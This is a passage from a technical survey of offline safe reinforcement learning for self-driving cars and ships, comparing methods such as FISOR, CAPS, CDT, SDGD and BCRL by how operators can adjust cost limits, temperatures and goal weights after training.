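At temperature 1, the products are $0.6 \times e^0 = 0.6$ for waiting and $0.3 \times e^1 = 0.82$ for passing wide. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.42 and 0.58. At temperature 3, the second product is $0.3 \times e^3 = 6.03$, so passing wide takes 91% of the total.

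An operator who has only the temperature-1 network can't work out the temperature-3 policy, because different logs could have produced the same network. If 42% of the drivers had waited, 58% had passed wide, and both actions had the same advantage, the policy would also be 0.42 and 0.58, and raising the temperature wouldn't change it.

A saved critic supplies the missing information. Because the critic estimates the advantages, the operator can correct the old policy with

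$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(\alpha_{\text{new}} - \alpha_{\text{old}})\, A_r(s,a)}.$$

In practice, the car would draw a batch of candidate actions from the old policy, weight each one by the exponential factor, and choose among them in proportion to those weights. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 multiplies the share of passing wide by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and rescaling then gives shares of 0.09 and 0.91.

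The same method works in reverse, but less reliably. At temperature 3, the policy waits only 9% of the time, so a batch of 16 candidates has a 22% chance of containing no waiting action. The car needs more candidates to recover the gentler policy when the original policy is sharper.

No correction can bring back the third action, because its share is zero and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. If the city lowered the required clearance to 0.3 metres, passing close would become acceptable. A new network trained at temperature 3 would then have shares of 0.01, 0.13 and 0.86, and the car would usually pass close, but with the old network it would keep passing wide. A real network might occasionally produce a close pass by mistake, but it has learned nothing about how to do it well.

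Re-ranking is also a weak way to make a policy safer if it only lowers the probability of unsafe steps. Haroon and Fleming note that when weights are based on recorded step costs, a safe step's weight is always $e^{1/\beta}$ times an unsafe step's, where $\beta$ is their temperature. They cap this ratio at 20, but the corridor example needed a ratio of about 31,000.

Designers could avoid this layer of fixing by saving a plain model of the logged behaviour alongside the critics. Passing close makes up 10% of the logs, so a batch of 16 candidates from such a model would include it 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues say that methods that sample from the logged behaviour and select by value perform surprisingly well. *ReGuide* (2026) lists several recent methods that steer a trained diffusion policy while it runs, for instance with gradients from a separate model of the robot's dynamics.

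FISOR builds the guidance into training to avoid the extra steering network that other guided diffusion methods need. This makes training simpler but the policy harder to adjust.

### What an operator can still adjust in FISOR

Of FISOR's listed settings, only the number of candidates takes effect after training. FISOR draws that many candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. Suppose waiting has a slightly lower $Q_h$ than passing wide, and the policy has temperature 1. The car waits 42% of the time with one candidate, 67% with two, and practically always with 16.

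The setting can therefore only add caution to the policy's own behaviour, which is what the car follows with a single candidate. It can't be used to favour comfort over speed or to bring back an excluded action. In the CarPush1 test, it also had little effect on safety.

An operator with access to the critics could also change the selection rule, for example by having the car reject any candidate with $Q_h$ above $-0.5$ instead of above 0. With the constructed $h$, the rule would then start to miss unavoidable violations at 394 steps away instead of 325. This adds some warning time but no clearance, because $h$ is $-1$ at every permitted distance from the truck. For more clearance, the designers have to relabel the logs and retrain.

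Loosening FISOR's cut-off after training has even less effect than tightening it, because the policy rarely generates the actions that a looser rule would allow.

### Values that depend on the weights

Saving the critics and a model of the logged behaviour would be enough to change the temperature, but not the weights inside the reward or the penalty on cost, because the critics depend on both.

Suppose the reward has two parts, speed and comfort, and the car reaches a junction. The left road is worth 10 for speed and 0 for comfort. The right road is worth 0 for speed and 8 for comfort. With a weight of 0.5 on each part, the left road is worth 5 and the right road 4, so the best value at the junction is 5.

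Suppose the designers try to keep the weights adjustable by training separate critics for speed and comfort. The speed critic gives the junction a value of 10, based on turning left, while the comfort critic gives it 8, based on turning right. Combining these with equal weights gives 9, a value that neither turn can achieve.

| Weight on comfort | True best value | Separate best values added |
|---|---|---|
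| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |

The sum is right at the two ends and too high everywhere between them. For any one policy $\pi$, values do add up: $V_w^\pi = w_1 V_1^\pi + w_2 V_2^\pi$. But the best policy changes with the weights, and taking the maximum separately for each goal can only raise the total:

$$\max_\pi \left(w_1 V_1^\pi + w_2 V_2^\pi\right) \;\le\; w_1 \max_\pi V_1^\pi + w_2 \max_\pi V_2^\pi.$$

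The two sides are equal only if a single policy is best for every goal that has a positive weight.

The error affects decisions made before the junction. Suppose another route avoids the junction and is worth 6 for both speed and comfort, so it is worth 6 with equal weights. The junction's true value is 5, but the combined critics estimate it at 9, so the car drives there and gets 5 instead of 6. At the junction, the critics can rank the two roads correctly, because their combined estimates for the roads are 5 and 4.

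The same problem arises with reward and cost. In the earlier example with the careful and reckless policies, no policy is worth more than 60 when cost has a weight of 3. But separately trained critics would combine the reckless policy's reward of 90 with the careful policy's cost of 0 and give a value of 90.

CAPS, the policy-switching method, saves computation by allowing this error. It learns one set of values for reward and one for cost, then extracts its intermediate policies from $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ at several weights $\lambda$. The learning takes two full training runs, and extracting each policy then takes much less computation. Chemingui and colleagues call this approach a fast heuristic and say the precise trade-off of each policy is unknown.

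Another approach starts from a set of saved policies. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses successor features, which record how much of each reward component a policy will collect. For any new weights, the policy's values are a weighted sum of these features. The algorithm uses the best value over all the saved policies. If the estimates are perfect, this can't exceed the true best value, so any error is an underestimate. But for policies that nobody has driven, the designers would have to estimate the features by off-policy evaluation, which was unreliable for costs in CAPS.

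Separate critics work without these complications when each decision has no later consequences. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing service. For each request, the system chooses one of 49 weight settings for ranking images. One critic predicts whether the user will save an image, and another whether the user will be shown images related to one another. A number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second prediction relative to the first.

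The system uses a discount factor of 0, so it considers only the current request. The critics' estimates therefore don't depend on assumptions about later choices, and adding the estimates is exact apart from prediction errors. In a live test, $\alpha = 0.17$ raised saves by 2.26% and lowered related-image views by 0.21%. Changing $\alpha$ to 0.24 with the same trained model raised saves by 0.66% and views by 0.30%.

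We can't treat a car this way, because braking now determines which actions are safe a second later. Zhou and colleagues also trained on a small share of live requests for which the system chose weight settings at random, but steering a car at random to collect better data would be dangerous.

### Trade-offs that no weight selects

Even with perfect critics for every weight, a weighted sum can't reach every compromise. Suppose the junction has a third road, with a value of 4 for both speed and comfort. It is more comfortable than the left road and faster than the right one, so some passengers might reasonably prefer it. Its weighted value is always 4. The better of the other two roads has its lowest weighted value, 4.44, when the weight on comfort is 0.56, so no weight selects the third road.

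No weighting selects the third road because, on a graph of speed against comfort, it lies below the straight line joining the other two. Maximising a weighted sum is like pushing a ruler towards the points from the outside, with the weights setting its angle, and the ruler always touches one of the other two roads first. If the third road were worth 5 for both goals, it would lie above the line, and weights on comfort between 0.5 and 0.625 would select it. Zhou and colleagues accordingly say that their sweep over weights finds only "supported" trade-offs, the standard name for those that some weight can select.

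Choosing at random between the outer roads avoids the dent on average. Turning left 40% of the time averages 4 for speed and 4.8 for comfort, which is better overall than the third road. But each trip is still either fast and rough or slow and smooth.

For safety, the difference between an average and a single drive can matter more. Suppose a fourth policy earns a reward of 70 and makes five steps of light contact in every drive. At every weight on cost, either the careful or the reckless policy scores higher than this steady one, so a designer who wants it can't get it by adjusting the weight. The earlier coin toss between the careful and reckless policies has the same average cost and earns more, but it uses the reckless policy in half the drives.

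Without random mixing between policies, a cost limit of 5 can select the steady policy, because only the careful and steady policies meet the limit and the steady one earns more reward. However, a Lagrangian method turns the limit back into a weight during training, so it may still miss the steady policy.

### When a fixed limit is the aim

Some designers want a limit that the operator can't change. An operator who is behind schedule has a reason to reduce the required clearance, and the risk may fall on a cyclist who had no say in the decision. Even well-meaning operators can misjudge risk, because a looser limit may seem fine after a few hundred trips without a crash even though its failure rate is far too high.

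A fixed policy is also easier to test. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. A controller with ten settings is in effect ten policies, so testing each to the same standard takes about 30,000. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, EU rules require a third party to assess machinery safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour". Assessment is presumably simpler if the operator can't alter the component afterwards.

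These are good arguments for fixing the safety limit, but they don't justify fixing everything else. Whether passengers prefer a fast or a smooth ride has little to do with the wall, and the operator could reasonably choose among policies that all respect the same limit. There is also little reason to stop an operator from making the limit stricter, so a sensible control would let the operator tighten it but not loosen it. FISOR's remaining adjustments roughly do this, though not by design.

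Because the limit is fixed during training, the operator can't correct the policy after noticing that the designers set $M$ too low or that the logs contain dangerous passes labelled as safe. Anyone who can replace the network's file can still install a policy trained with a looser rule, so the protection depends on who has access to the car's software.

### Offline methods that leave the choice open

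Designers can learn from a fixed dataset without committing to one set of weights. In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) learn the best policy for every possible weighting from a single batch of clinical data. They apply this to treating schizophrenia, where patients differ in how much they care about symptoms, weight gain and quality of life. The analysts don't know these preferences when they process the data.

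The method starts from the last decision. For two goals, the value of each treatment is a straight line in the weight, and the best value is the upper edge of all the lines. One of their illustrations has four actions, which are best over these ranges:

| Value for first goal | Value for second goal | Weight on second goal where the action is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Below 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
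| 0.2 | 0.7 | Above 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | None |

The algorithm keeps the whole upper edge and passes it back to the previous decision, so it avoids the error of adding best values that were learned separately. A patient whose weight is 0.42 can also see that two treatments are almost equally good and choose between them on price or convenience.

This approach suits a few treatment decisions better than a 1,000-step drive, because the upper edge has a corner wherever the best action changes, and averaging over many possible next states can combine the corners from all of those states. Lizotte and colleagues use linear models, a fixed number of decisions and data from trials that usually assigned treatments at random. They don't impose a hard safety constraint, but their method shows that offline learning doesn't have to fix the weights.

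The temperature can stay adjustable in a neural network too. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, present CFGRL, which keeps the logged behaviour and the preference for better actions separate until the policy acts:

1. Label each logged action good if its advantage is zero or more, and bad otherwise.
2. Train one network to generate logged actions given the label. Hide the label 10% of the time, so that the network also learns the logged behaviour as a whole.
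3. At each stage of generating an action, compute the network's output without a label, $v_{\text{all}}$, and with the label "good", $v_{\text{good}}$. Combine them as

$$v = (1-w)\,v_{\text{all}} + w\,v_{\text{good}}.$$

The operator can change $w$ at any time. At $w = 0$, the policy imitates all the logged actions. At $w = 1$, it imitates only the good ones, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference between the good actions and the rest.

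Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with weighted behaviour cloning on 17 simulated tasks without safety constraints, using a diffusion policy and the same learned values for both. CFGRL scored higher on 14 tasks and equally on one. The results varied widely between runs, but adjustability didn't seem to reduce performance. In theory, a yes-or-no label should make every $w$ above zero equivalent, and Frans and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of increasing $w$ further is empirical. CFGRL also takes the advantages as given, so it addresses only the first layer of fixing.

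Conditioning achieves the same result by making the trade-off an input to the policy. In LION, the method that Swazinna and colleagues build on, each simulated trajectory in training uses a randomly sampled weighting between estimated return and closeness to the logs, which the policy receives as an input. After training, the operator can choose any setting from only imitating the logs to only maximizing estimated return.

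Choosing a good setting still requires trials on the system. Swazinna and colleagues tested automatic searches on 19 datasets. One search started with pure imitation and moved towards reward until the policy performed worse than the logged one. Performance rarely fell below the logged level during the search, and the settings it found were almost as good as those from the best searches. But every step involved running the policy on the system and measuring its return, which would be a poor guide to the risk of a rare crash.

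Operators cannot change the weights after training in FISOR and similar methods because of how designers built them, not because of a general limit on offline learning. Chemingui and colleagues name three offline safe methods that accept a new cost limit after training: CAPS, CDT and CCAC.

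## Building in a cost budget that can be changed

A cost limit is one of the easier trade-offs to keep adjustable after training, because it is a single number that a network can take as an input. The operator could allow the car 5 units of cost on one trip and 20 on the next with the same trained model. The limit is still a soft constraint, though, and changing it doesn't change what counts as a cost.

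Lagrangian methods can't simply vary the cost limit during training. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains that the multiplier responds to the gap between the estimated cost and the limit, so a moving limit can make the multiplier unstable and cause training to diverge. The paper's method, CDT, has no multiplier.

### Asking for a total cost

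CDT treats control as a prediction problem. For each logged step, it separately adds up the reward and the cost from that step to the end of the drive. It trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the logged action from the recent history and these two totals. When the trained model drives the car, the operator supplies the two totals.

After each step, CDT subtracts what the car has just earned and spent. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, write the rule as

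$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t.$$

If the operator asks for a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, and the first step earns 2 and costs 1, the next inputs are 78 and 9.

The reward and cost targets can conflict. Suppose the best logged drive with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of only 60. A request for a reward of 80 at a cost of 10 then has no example in the logs, and the logs don't show which target the network should prioritize. Liu and colleagues found that adding a cost target to an ordinary transformer policy hardly ensures safety.

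One remedy is to create training examples for impossible requests. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version inspired by CDT. It takes the highest-reward logged drive within the cost limit and raises its totals to match the request. If that drive had a reward of 60 and a cost of 8, and the request is for a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, the method adds 20 to the remaining reward total and 2 to the remaining cost total at every step. The network then learns to imitate this drive when it receives that request, so the cost limit takes priority over the reward.

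*SaFormer* (2023) describes another sequence model that takes a cost limit as an input. One model was trained on each dataset of logs from the running robot HalfCheetah, and together the models met 11 of 12 cost limits. The one miss was the strictest limit on the smallest dataset, which had 202 trajectories.

TREBI, also from 2023, uses a diffusion model to plan a stretch of the drive at once. Planners of this type use cost predictions for partly denoised plans to set how strongly they favour lower cost over higher reward. Chen and colleagues found these predictions unreliable, so a planner can favour lower cost at the wrong time.

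Researchers disagree about whether TREBI belongs in this group. Chemingui and colleagues class it as a method with a fixed limit, while Chen and colleagues list it as adaptive and tested it with a limit that changed during an episode. The title of the TREBI paper, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, supports listing it as adaptive.

### CAPS: filtering the actions of several policies

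CAPS doesn't put the limit into a network at all. It trains at least two policies, one that maximises reward and one that minimises cost, and keeps the value functions from both. At each step, it chooses an action as follows:

1. Let each policy propose an action.
2. Keep the actions for which

$$Q_c(s,a) + \text{cost so far} \le \text{limit}.$$

3. Take the remaining action with the highest $Q_r$.
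4. If no action remains, take the one with the lowest $Q_c$.

Suppose the car has already spent 4 units of cost and the limit is 10:

| Policy | Proposed action | $Q_c$ | $Q_c$ plus cost so far | $Q_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | Brake lightly | 7 | 11 | 20 |
| Lowest cost | Brake hard | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Only hard braking passes. With a limit of 12, both actions pass and the car brakes lightly. The operator can change the limit at any step because it appears only in this comparison.

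$Q_c$ estimates the cost if the lowest-cost policy takes over after the next step. An action that passes the check therefore leaves the car a way to finish within its budget, at least on average. The car can repeat the check and keep choosing fast actions until little of the budget remains.

The reward estimate is less consistent with how the car will drive. $Q_r$ estimates the reward from following the highest-reward policy from then on, even if the filter will later reject that policy's actions. At the earlier fork, CAPS could therefore make the same mistake as FISOR and turn left for a reward of 10 that the budget will prevent the car from collecting.

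Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on the expected future cost. At step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, it is at most

$$\max\{V_c(s),\; \text{limit} - \text{cost so far}\} + (T-t)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $V_c(s)$ is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from the current state, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on how much chance can change $V_c$ in one step. For any given action, $V_c$ differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between any two possible next states.

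If every action has only one outcome, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound is tight. On a wet road, the bound may be too loose to be of much use. With 1,000 steps left, the extra term is 10 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 if $\varepsilon = 1$. The proof also assumes that $Q_c$ is exact, although Chemingui and colleagues say that allowing for a bounded error is straightforward.

Two policies gave most of the benefit. Four did somewhat better and eight added little, so Chemingui and colleagues used two in their main tests. The policies share most of one network, which improves the overall results but makes the cautious policy less cautious. In one version on CarGoal1, sharing raised that policy's reward from about −0.1 to 0.33 and its cost from near 0 to about 20. CAPS switches to this policy when the budget runs low, so a cost of about 20 makes it a poor fallback when the limit is 10.

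### CCAC and SDGD: making the limit an input

CCAC, from *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the cost limit to both the policy and the critics, so the critics can estimate different values for strict and loose limits. In principle, this avoids CAPS's mistake at the fork, because the reward critic can learn that a car with a small budget won't collect the 10. But the network has to learn how behaviour changes with the limit, and the logs it learns from may contain few good examples at any particular limit.

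In practice, CCAC often either far exceeded the cost limit or stayed within it but earned little reward. In Chen and colleagues' tests with a limit of 10, its cost on the CarButton1 navigation task was 33 times the limit. It stayed within the limit on all nine driving tasks, but earned less reward on each than the worst logged drive. Brahmanage and Kumar found the same pattern on the driving tasks. Both groups were comparing CCAC with their own methods, so neither had much reason to tune it well.

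SDGD, Chen and colleagues' method, is a diffusion planner that treats the limit and the reward differently. The limit determines which plans the model should generate, and reward only chooses among them. During training, the model learns to generate logged trajectories both with and without information about their total cost. When it plans, it changes the noisy plan $\tau$ in the direction

$$(1+w)\,s(\tau, l) - w\,s(\tau) + \lambda\,\nabla R(\tau).$$

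The term $s(\tau, l)$ points towards plans that suit the limit $l$, and $s(\tau)$ points towards logged plans in general. A larger $w$ amplifies the difference between them, as in CFGRL. The last term moves the plan towards higher predicted reward, and $\lambda$ sets how far.

Following predicted reward can still raise the cost, because the fastest logged drives often scrape the wall. SDGD therefore changes the rewards before it trains the reward predictor. The car carries out only the first few steps of a plan before planning again, so SDGD gives a large penalty to any trajectory with a cost in those steps. It doesn't penalize a collision later in the plan, since the car can still replan to avoid it.

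The penalty is large enough that every trajectory with an early violation ranks below every trajectory without one. For example, suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, a plan has 32 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$. The total reward then ranges from 0 to 27.5, so the penalty has to exceed 27.5.

Chen and colleagues swapped the two mechanisms to test whether the limit and the reward need different treatment. The swapped version exceeded the limit on all five tasks tested, with normalised costs from 1.11 to 9.38. In a separate test without the penalty for early violations, stronger reward guidance raised reward but also pushed the cost over the limit.

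One trained SDGD model stayed within cost limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks, and it earned more reward as the limit rose. Chen and colleagues also raised the limit *within* an episode, from 1 to 3 to 10, without retraining the model. SDGD's cost stayed below the current limit throughout, and its reward improved as the limit loosened.

This is good evidence that a planner can respond to a new limit while running, but the limit only became looser. Tightening it is harder, because the car can't undo costs it has already incurred and may be in a state where some further cost is unavoidable.

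SDGD is also slow, making 2.1 decisions a second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 1.1 for TREBI. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 6.6 metres between SDGD's decisions.

### BCRL: learning which budgets are enough

Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL, extends the idea of a feasible region to budgets above zero. Let $V_C^*(s)$ be the lowest discounted future cost that any policy can achieve on average from state $s$. With a remaining budget $\delta$, the safe set contains all states with

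$$V_C^*(s) \le \delta,$$

and the safe actions in a state are those with $Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta$. A state that needs at least 2 units of future cost is therefore safe with a budget of 3 and unsafe with a budget of 1. Every safe state has at least one safe action, because $V_C^*$ is the lowest $Q_C^*$ in that state.

The remaining budget becomes part of the state, next to the car's position and speed. Training works as follows:

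1. Learn $V_C^*$ and $Q_C^*$ from the logs with IQL, ignoring reward and minimising cost.
2. For each logged step, draw a random budget between $Q_C^*(s,a)$ and the largest possible budget. Compute the budget that remains in the next state.
3. Train IQL on these extended steps to maximise reward, then extract the policy by weighted behaviour cloning.

Step 2 teaches the policy what it may do with each budget. Suppose light braking has $Q_C^* = 3$ and moderate braking has 0.5. Only moderate braking appears in the training data for a budget of 2, but both appear for a budget of 5, where the policy learns to prefer light braking because it is faster.

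Training can use every logged step, since for each action some budget is large enough to allow it. The reward values also depend on the remaining budget, so they exclude rewards that the car could collect only by exceeding it. At the fork, a car with a small budget would learn to go right.

The method has no separate safety check when the car drives. Brahmanage and Kumar found that imitating the extended data was enough to keep the policy close to the safe actions. But if the network underestimates an action's cost, that action enters the training data with budgets too small for it, and the policy learns to choose it.

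### Why exact accounting goes over budget

The obvious way to update the budget is to subtract what the car has spent:

$$\delta' = \frac{\delta - c(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

We divide by $\gamma$ because the limit applies to discounted cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an unused budget of 10 grows to about 27 after 100 steps. An operator who counts every contact equally, whenever it occurs, would find this lenient.

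If each action has only one outcome, exact tracking works perfectly. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a deterministic policy stays within the limit if and only if it always chooses safe actions. If outcomes are random, the budget can become too small by chance alone.

Suppose the car has a budget of 5 and takes an action with no immediate cost, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Half the time the road ahead is clear, and finishing the drive adds at least 2 units of cost. Otherwise a truck blocks the lane, and finishing adds at least 6. The action's value is $Q_C^* = (2+6)/2 = 4$, which is below the budget, so the action counts as safe.

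Exact tracking leaves a budget of 5 in both cases. When the truck is there, the best the car can do is take the lowest-cost route, which has a cost of 6. When the road is clear, the car may use all 5. Its average cost is then 5.5, which is over the limit even though every estimate was correct. CAPS tracks its budget in the same way, which is why its bound needs the term with $\varepsilon$.

BCRL uses a different update, which Brahmanage and Kumar call soft budget-tracking:

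$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The fraction is the slack, the part of the budget that the car is not expected to need. Here it is $5 - 4 = 1$. The new budget is the amount the next state requires plus this slack.

| Next state | Lowest possible cost | Budget with exact tracking | Most the car spends with exact tracking | Budget with soft update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
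| Clear road | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Blocked lane | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

The soft update always leaves enough budget to continue. It also keeps the average right, because $Q_C^*(s,a)$ equals the immediate cost plus the discounted average of $V_C^*(s')$:

$$c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta'] = c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_C^*(s')] + \delta - Q_C^*(s,a) = \delta.$$

Applying this at every step shows that the expected total cost is at most the starting budget. The proof assumes exact cost values and a policy that chooses only safe actions. The starting budget varies between trips in the same way. If half the trips need at least 1 unit of cost and half need at least 5, a limit of 4 gives them budgets of 2 and 6.

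The guarantee therefore holds only on average. An operator who sets a limit of 5 may see the car spend 7 on a drive with a blocked lane. Exact tracking had a higher average in this example, but its worst case was 6. The soft update meets the limit on average by spending less after good luck and more after bad luck, and a run of bad luck can raise the budget repeatedly.

A limit of zero is an exception, because the guarantee would amount to a hard constraint if the values were exact. But a neural network's small errors would again make perfectly safe actions appear to exceed the limit.

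The soft update is vulnerable to estimation errors in a way that exact tracking isn't, because its formula leaves out the cost the car actually incurs. Suppose the car has a budget of 5, the network predicts a cost of 0.2 for an action, and the car scrapes the wall at a cost of 1. If the car then needs to incur no further cost, exact tracking leaves 4, but the soft update leaves 4.8. Many such underestimates could add up to a large overspend without reducing the budget much.

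### From a grid to the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar first tested the budget rule on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal but didn't always move as intended. They knew the exact probabilities, so they could compute the best policy and compare theirs with it. BCRL's approach met the cost limit whenever any policy could, but earned slightly less reward than the best policy. The gap closed as the moves became more reliable. This result supports the theory, but it doesn't test the learned cost values that BCRL depends on in larger problems.

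On DSRL, BCRL was safe on all 38 tasks by the benchmark's lenient average over three limits. Its average normalised cost was 0.57 on Safety-Gymnasium, 0.67 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.81 on MetaDrive. Training and testing took a few minutes, compared with two to three hours for the other methods.

Some results went far over the limit, which the averages don't show. On PointButton1, the mean cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so at least one result must have been several times the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar also used exact tracking for MetaDrive and the soft update for the other simulators, so a designer has to decide beforehand how much randomness matters.

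The Singapore Strait test used about two years of recorded ship movements. In each simulated trip, the policy steered one ship while the others repeated their recorded routes. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 100, and coming within 555 metres of another vessel added 1 to the cost. The test used the most crowded fifth of the scenarios, with three training runs and 100 trips for each.

| Policy | Close-quarters rate | Trips that reached the goal | Average distance from the captain's route | Average speed (metres per second) |
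|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m | 4.4 |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m | 3.7 |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m | 5.7 |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m | 8.5 |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m | 21.4 |

BCRL reached the goal most often and sailed most like real captains. CCAC had the fewest close encounters, but it never reached the goal and averaged about 42 knots, far too fast for a cargo ship. BCRL's safety gain was modest, however. Its close-encounter rate fell by four percentage points, with a standard deviation of three points between training runs, and CAPS's rate was slightly lower.

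The test also can't show how other captains would react to the ship, because their routes were fixed. A real captain might turn away and prevent a close encounter, or make an unexpected turn and cause one.

### When lowering the target does nothing

In September 2026, Haroon and Fleming published a test of whether CDT's cost target works. They trained CDT on 15 DSRL tasks, then ran each trained model with targets from the full budget down to a fifth of it. On eight navigation tasks, CDT exceeded the budget at every target. The table shows its average cost on these tasks, where the budget was 25, and on PointCircle2 for comparison.

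| Task | Target 25 | Target 15 | Target 10 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 37.8 | 39.1 | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| CarGoal2 | 65.2 | 62.2 | 57.4 | 62.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 35.7 | 36.4 | 34.1 | 30.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 64.8 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 51.7 |
| CarButton1 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| CarButton2 | 112.9 | 100.2 | 103.8 | 114.9 |
| PointButton1 | 101.2 | 104.4 | 101.0 | 100.4 |
| PointButton2 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 101.4 | 103.3 |
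| PointCircle2 | 32.2 | 18.8 | 14.9 | 10.2 |

On three of the eight tasks, the lowest target gave a higher cost than the full budget did. On those tasks, an operator who lowered the target to that level because the car was over budget would not have reduced the cost.

Lowering the target did work on other tasks. It brought the cost within budget on PointCircle2, and all five tasks with a speed limit were safe at the lower targets. On five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a budget of 10, a target of 2 kept every average cost between 0.1 and 9.4. But even on these tasks, the target predicted the cost poorly. BallCircle's average cost was 9.4 at a target of 2, so an operator would have to run the policy to find out what cost each target produces.

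Haroon and Fleming attribute the failures to CDT looking for a combination of reward and cost that these logs don't contain. The logs did contain safe driving, since imitating only the drives within budget was safe on seven of the eight tasks. But that policy earned a reward of 10.1 on CarGoal1, while CDT earned about 25. CDT may therefore have had no good example to follow when given targets of low cost and high reward. Ni and colleagues similarly warn that an unrealistically high reward target can lead to violations.

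Luck can make the problem worse. Suppose the logs contain 50 careful drives and 50 reckless ones. Each careful drive has a reward of 60 and a cost of 0. Each reckless drive has a reward of 90, but half of them happen to meet no obstacle and have a cost of 0, while the other half have a cost of 20. If an operator asks for a reward of 90 and a cost of 0, the only matching drives are the 25 lucky reckless ones, so the policy learns to drive recklessly, and its average cost is 10. If the operator asks for a reward of 90 and a cost of 20 instead, the policy copies the unlucky reckless drives, and its average cost is still 10.

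Liu and colleagues acknowledge that lucky starting conditions can put high-reward, low-cost drives into a dataset. The navigation tasks are more complex than the example, and the robot can partly see what lies ahead, so luck probably explains only some of the failure there. CAPS and BCRL should be less vulnerable to luck because their cost critics average the good and bad outcomes of the same action.

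Other tests of CDT fit this result. Chemingui and colleagues found it safe on 11 of 38 tasks at the strictest cost limits they tested and on 25 at the loosest, compared with 18 and 33 for CAPS. When Hu and colleagues varied the limit, CDT exceeded it on CarButton1 and PointButton1.

Hu and colleagues' method, QPT, uses a transformer like CDT's to generate one action for each of several pairs of reward and cost targets. Unlike CDT, it then discards the actions that a cost critic predicts will exceed their cost targets, and uses a reward critic to choose among the rest. With a cost limit of 10, QPT stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks, including the eight on which CDT failed.

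This is a promising fix, but Hu and colleagues chose the best configuration for each task after seeing its measured cost, which a designer with only logs can't do. QPT also trains its cost critic towards the lower of two estimates, which is less cautious than using the higher one, as FISOR and FOCAL do.

Handling several budgets at once is harder still. An operator might want separate limits for collisions and speeding, in combinations that nobody tried in training. Ni and colleagues found that CDT severely violated the limits when given such combinations. Their method, CORMA, has one network per budget to predict how much reward is realistic within that budget, and another network to weight the predictions.

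The weights matter because the combined target is roughly an average. If the collision budget allows a reward of 80 and the speeding budget only 60, equal weights and equally confident predictions give a target of 70, which is too high for the speeding budget. Ni and colleagues report that CORMA handled unseen combinations better than earlier methods and took 37% less time per decision than transformer-based ones.

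### What the user can change

An adjustable limit is useful only if the measured cost follows it, so testers should run the policy at every limit that operators will be allowed to choose. They should also test changes during a drive, especially reductions. In BCRL, an operator can reset the budget partway through, but the guarantee applies only if the new budget is at least $V_C^*(s)$, the lowest cost achievable from the current state. If the lowest-cost route available to the car would still add 3 units, setting the budget to 2 can't reduce that.

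| Method | What the user sets | When it can change | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Target cost and target reward | Before or during a drive | None; the target had little effect on eight navigation tasks |
| TREBI | Cost limit | Before or during a drive | Depends on a network that predicts the cost of unfinished plans |
| CAPS | Cost limit | At any step | Average cost within the limit plus $(T-t)\varepsilon$, if $Q_c$ is exact and the limit is achievable |
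| CCAC | Cost limit | Before or during a drive | Depends on critics that generalise correctly between limits |
| SDGD | Cost limit | Before each new plan | No bound on total cost; the theory covers only the extra cost caused by seeking reward |
| BCRL | Starting budget | Before a drive, or during it if the new budget is large enough | Average discounted cost within the budget, if the cost values are exact and the policy chooses only safe actions |
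| QPT | Cost limit | Before or during a drive | No bound tied to the limit; the theory compares it with plain imitation when outcomes are almost certain |

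## Building in preferences between goals that can be changed

A cost limit controls how much harm the car may do, but an operator may also want to change how the car weighs goals that have little to do with harm. A commuter may care mostly about speed, and someone with a sleeping child about comfort. The operator could describe each passenger's preferences with a vector of weights $\omega$, for example 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for comfort. To train a car that responds to these weights, designers need logs with a separate reward for each goal.

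### Giving the policy the weights

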